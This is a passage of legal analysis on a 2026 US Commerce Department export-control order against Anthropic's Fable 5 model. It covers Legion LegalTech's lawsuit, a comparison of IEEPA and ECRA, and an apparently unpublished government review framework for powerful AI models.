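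It could still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that Commerce had acted completely outside its powers. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a textile company's challenge to its place on Commerce's Entity List because the company had not shown that Commerce violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The missing process under section 4817 might meet that standard, but the government could rely on section 744.22 instead.

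Anthropic could also have brought a First Amendment retaliation claim. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Those facts would help the company show hostility, though officials could answer that they had received a specific complaint about Fable 5. Overall, there was perhaps a roughly even chance that a court would have left the order in place, even though a judge free to decide the legal questions afresh would probably have rejected most of it.

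### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the first court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada, and the order directly affected them. Legion said losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

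Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Business Standard that he feared the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (*AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion asked the court to set the order aside and sought a preliminary injunction. As a paying customer, it had a stronger claim to have been harmed than a member of the public who only wanted to try the model.

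MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion alleged the order exceeded ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act and IEEPA. According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion also argued that the model and its outputs are informational materials.

Because Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, Commerce could answer Legion's IEEPA claim by saying that the exception limits only powers granted by that act. The claim is stronger when combined with Legion's claim under ECRA. If hosted access is a service, ECRA's general power over exports doesn't cover it, so Commerce would need IEEPA, where the exception applies. If Commerce insists that hosted access is an export of technology, it has to defend its doubtful reading of "export". The regulations in part 744 still list IEEPA among their sources of authority, which gives Legion a little support in the text.

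Section 4821 was an obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim, so Legion's best chance was probably its argument that the order plainly exceeded ECRA. A court could have issued the first ruling on whether an AI model is informational material, but it could also have decided the case without reaching that question.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left no order for an injunction to stop. No ruling on the merits appears to have become public by early December 2026. Legion could argue that the case should continue because Commerce might act again, and the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that the government must show it can't reasonably be expected to repeat conduct it has stopped. Lutnick's reservation of rights on 26 June would support Legion's argument, though his full withdrawal four days later would weaken it. A judge might decide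 that a dispute about a future model should wait until there is a new order.

### IEEPA and ECRA compared

| | IEEPA | ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | A national-security or foreign-policy reason, without a declared emergency |
| Object | Dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, including many services | Exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, plus a few kinds of services by Americans |
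| Exception for information | A statutory exception for informational materials | No matching statutory exception, though Commerce's regulations leave out published software and technology |
| Judicial review | Ordinary APA claims against an agency, as well as claims that the president exceeded the act | No ordinary APA claims, but constitutional claims and a narrow claim of clear excess of power |
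| Speed | Immediate after a declaration, with consultation where possible and a report to Congress | Immediate by private letter to one company |
| Maximum civil penalty before inflation | $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

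The differences in the table largely explain why the government chose ECRA. Lutnick could send one letter on a Friday without asking Trump to declare an emergency or explain a foreign threat to Congress. He did not have to publish his reasons, and Anthropic could not seek ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS already had staff and regulations for this kind of letter. Anthropic could also have challenged an IEEPA order with the arguments that defeated the TikTok ban in 2020.

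The Harvard Law Review calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis, citing the informational-materials exception and the lack of a direct OFAC equivalent to an "is informed" letter. The exception does create litigation risk, and the lack of an equivalent letter makes IEEPA less convenient. But IEEPA fits a ban on serving foreign customers better than ECRA does, because it doesn't require an "export". By relying on ECRA, the government avoided the exception but took on the difficulty of fitting the ban within the definition of "export".

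Neither statute gave the government clear power to stop Anthropic from serving Americans. Lutnick managed to do so only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American customers from its foreign ones in time. A company that had verified nationality from the start could have cut off foreigners and kept Fable 5 running for Americans. It would have had strong reasons to do so carefully, since ECRA makes it a crime to wilfully violate an export order or cause someone else to violate it, according to a Justice Department court filing.

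### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

On 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for this restriction, and called it a short-term step while they developed a repeatable process for later releases. The government appears not to have needed a licensing order against OpenAI.

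That process was supposed to come from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing powerful models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered, who had access to its text, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

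No licensing statute supports the framework, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose mandatory permits without one. Its practical force comes mostly from the chance that Commerce might send another letter.

Kessler was fairly open about this in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the pressure, though a developer that refuses would still have legal arguments against any letter that followed.

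The developer might even challenge the threat itself. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use the threat of regulation to coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Kessler's remark would be useful evidence, but the developer would have to show that officials were targeting speech, and not just a model's ability to break into computers. A company that has agreed to cooperate would also have trouble proving coercion without sacrificing the relationship it was trying to protect.

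By early December 2026, Commerce had apparently not issued a general licensing rule for AI models. The accord and order of 29 September did not provide one. Outsiders can't rule out that Commerce has sent another private letter, because it doesn't normally publish them.

BIS's November 2026 rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad took a different legal route from the letter to Anthropic because it controls chips rather than access. BIS (2026) said that Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. According to the National Law Review, even chips already installed can need a new authorisation if the data centre changes how it uses them.

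That approach lets BIS restrict some remote access without claiming that the access itself is an export. But it depends on a controlled chip leaving the United States or moving between foreign owners, so it would not work for Fable 5 running on American chips in Virginia. To stop foreigners from using a model hosted there, Commerce still has to rely on the disputed theory in the June letter, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or another law that covers the service.
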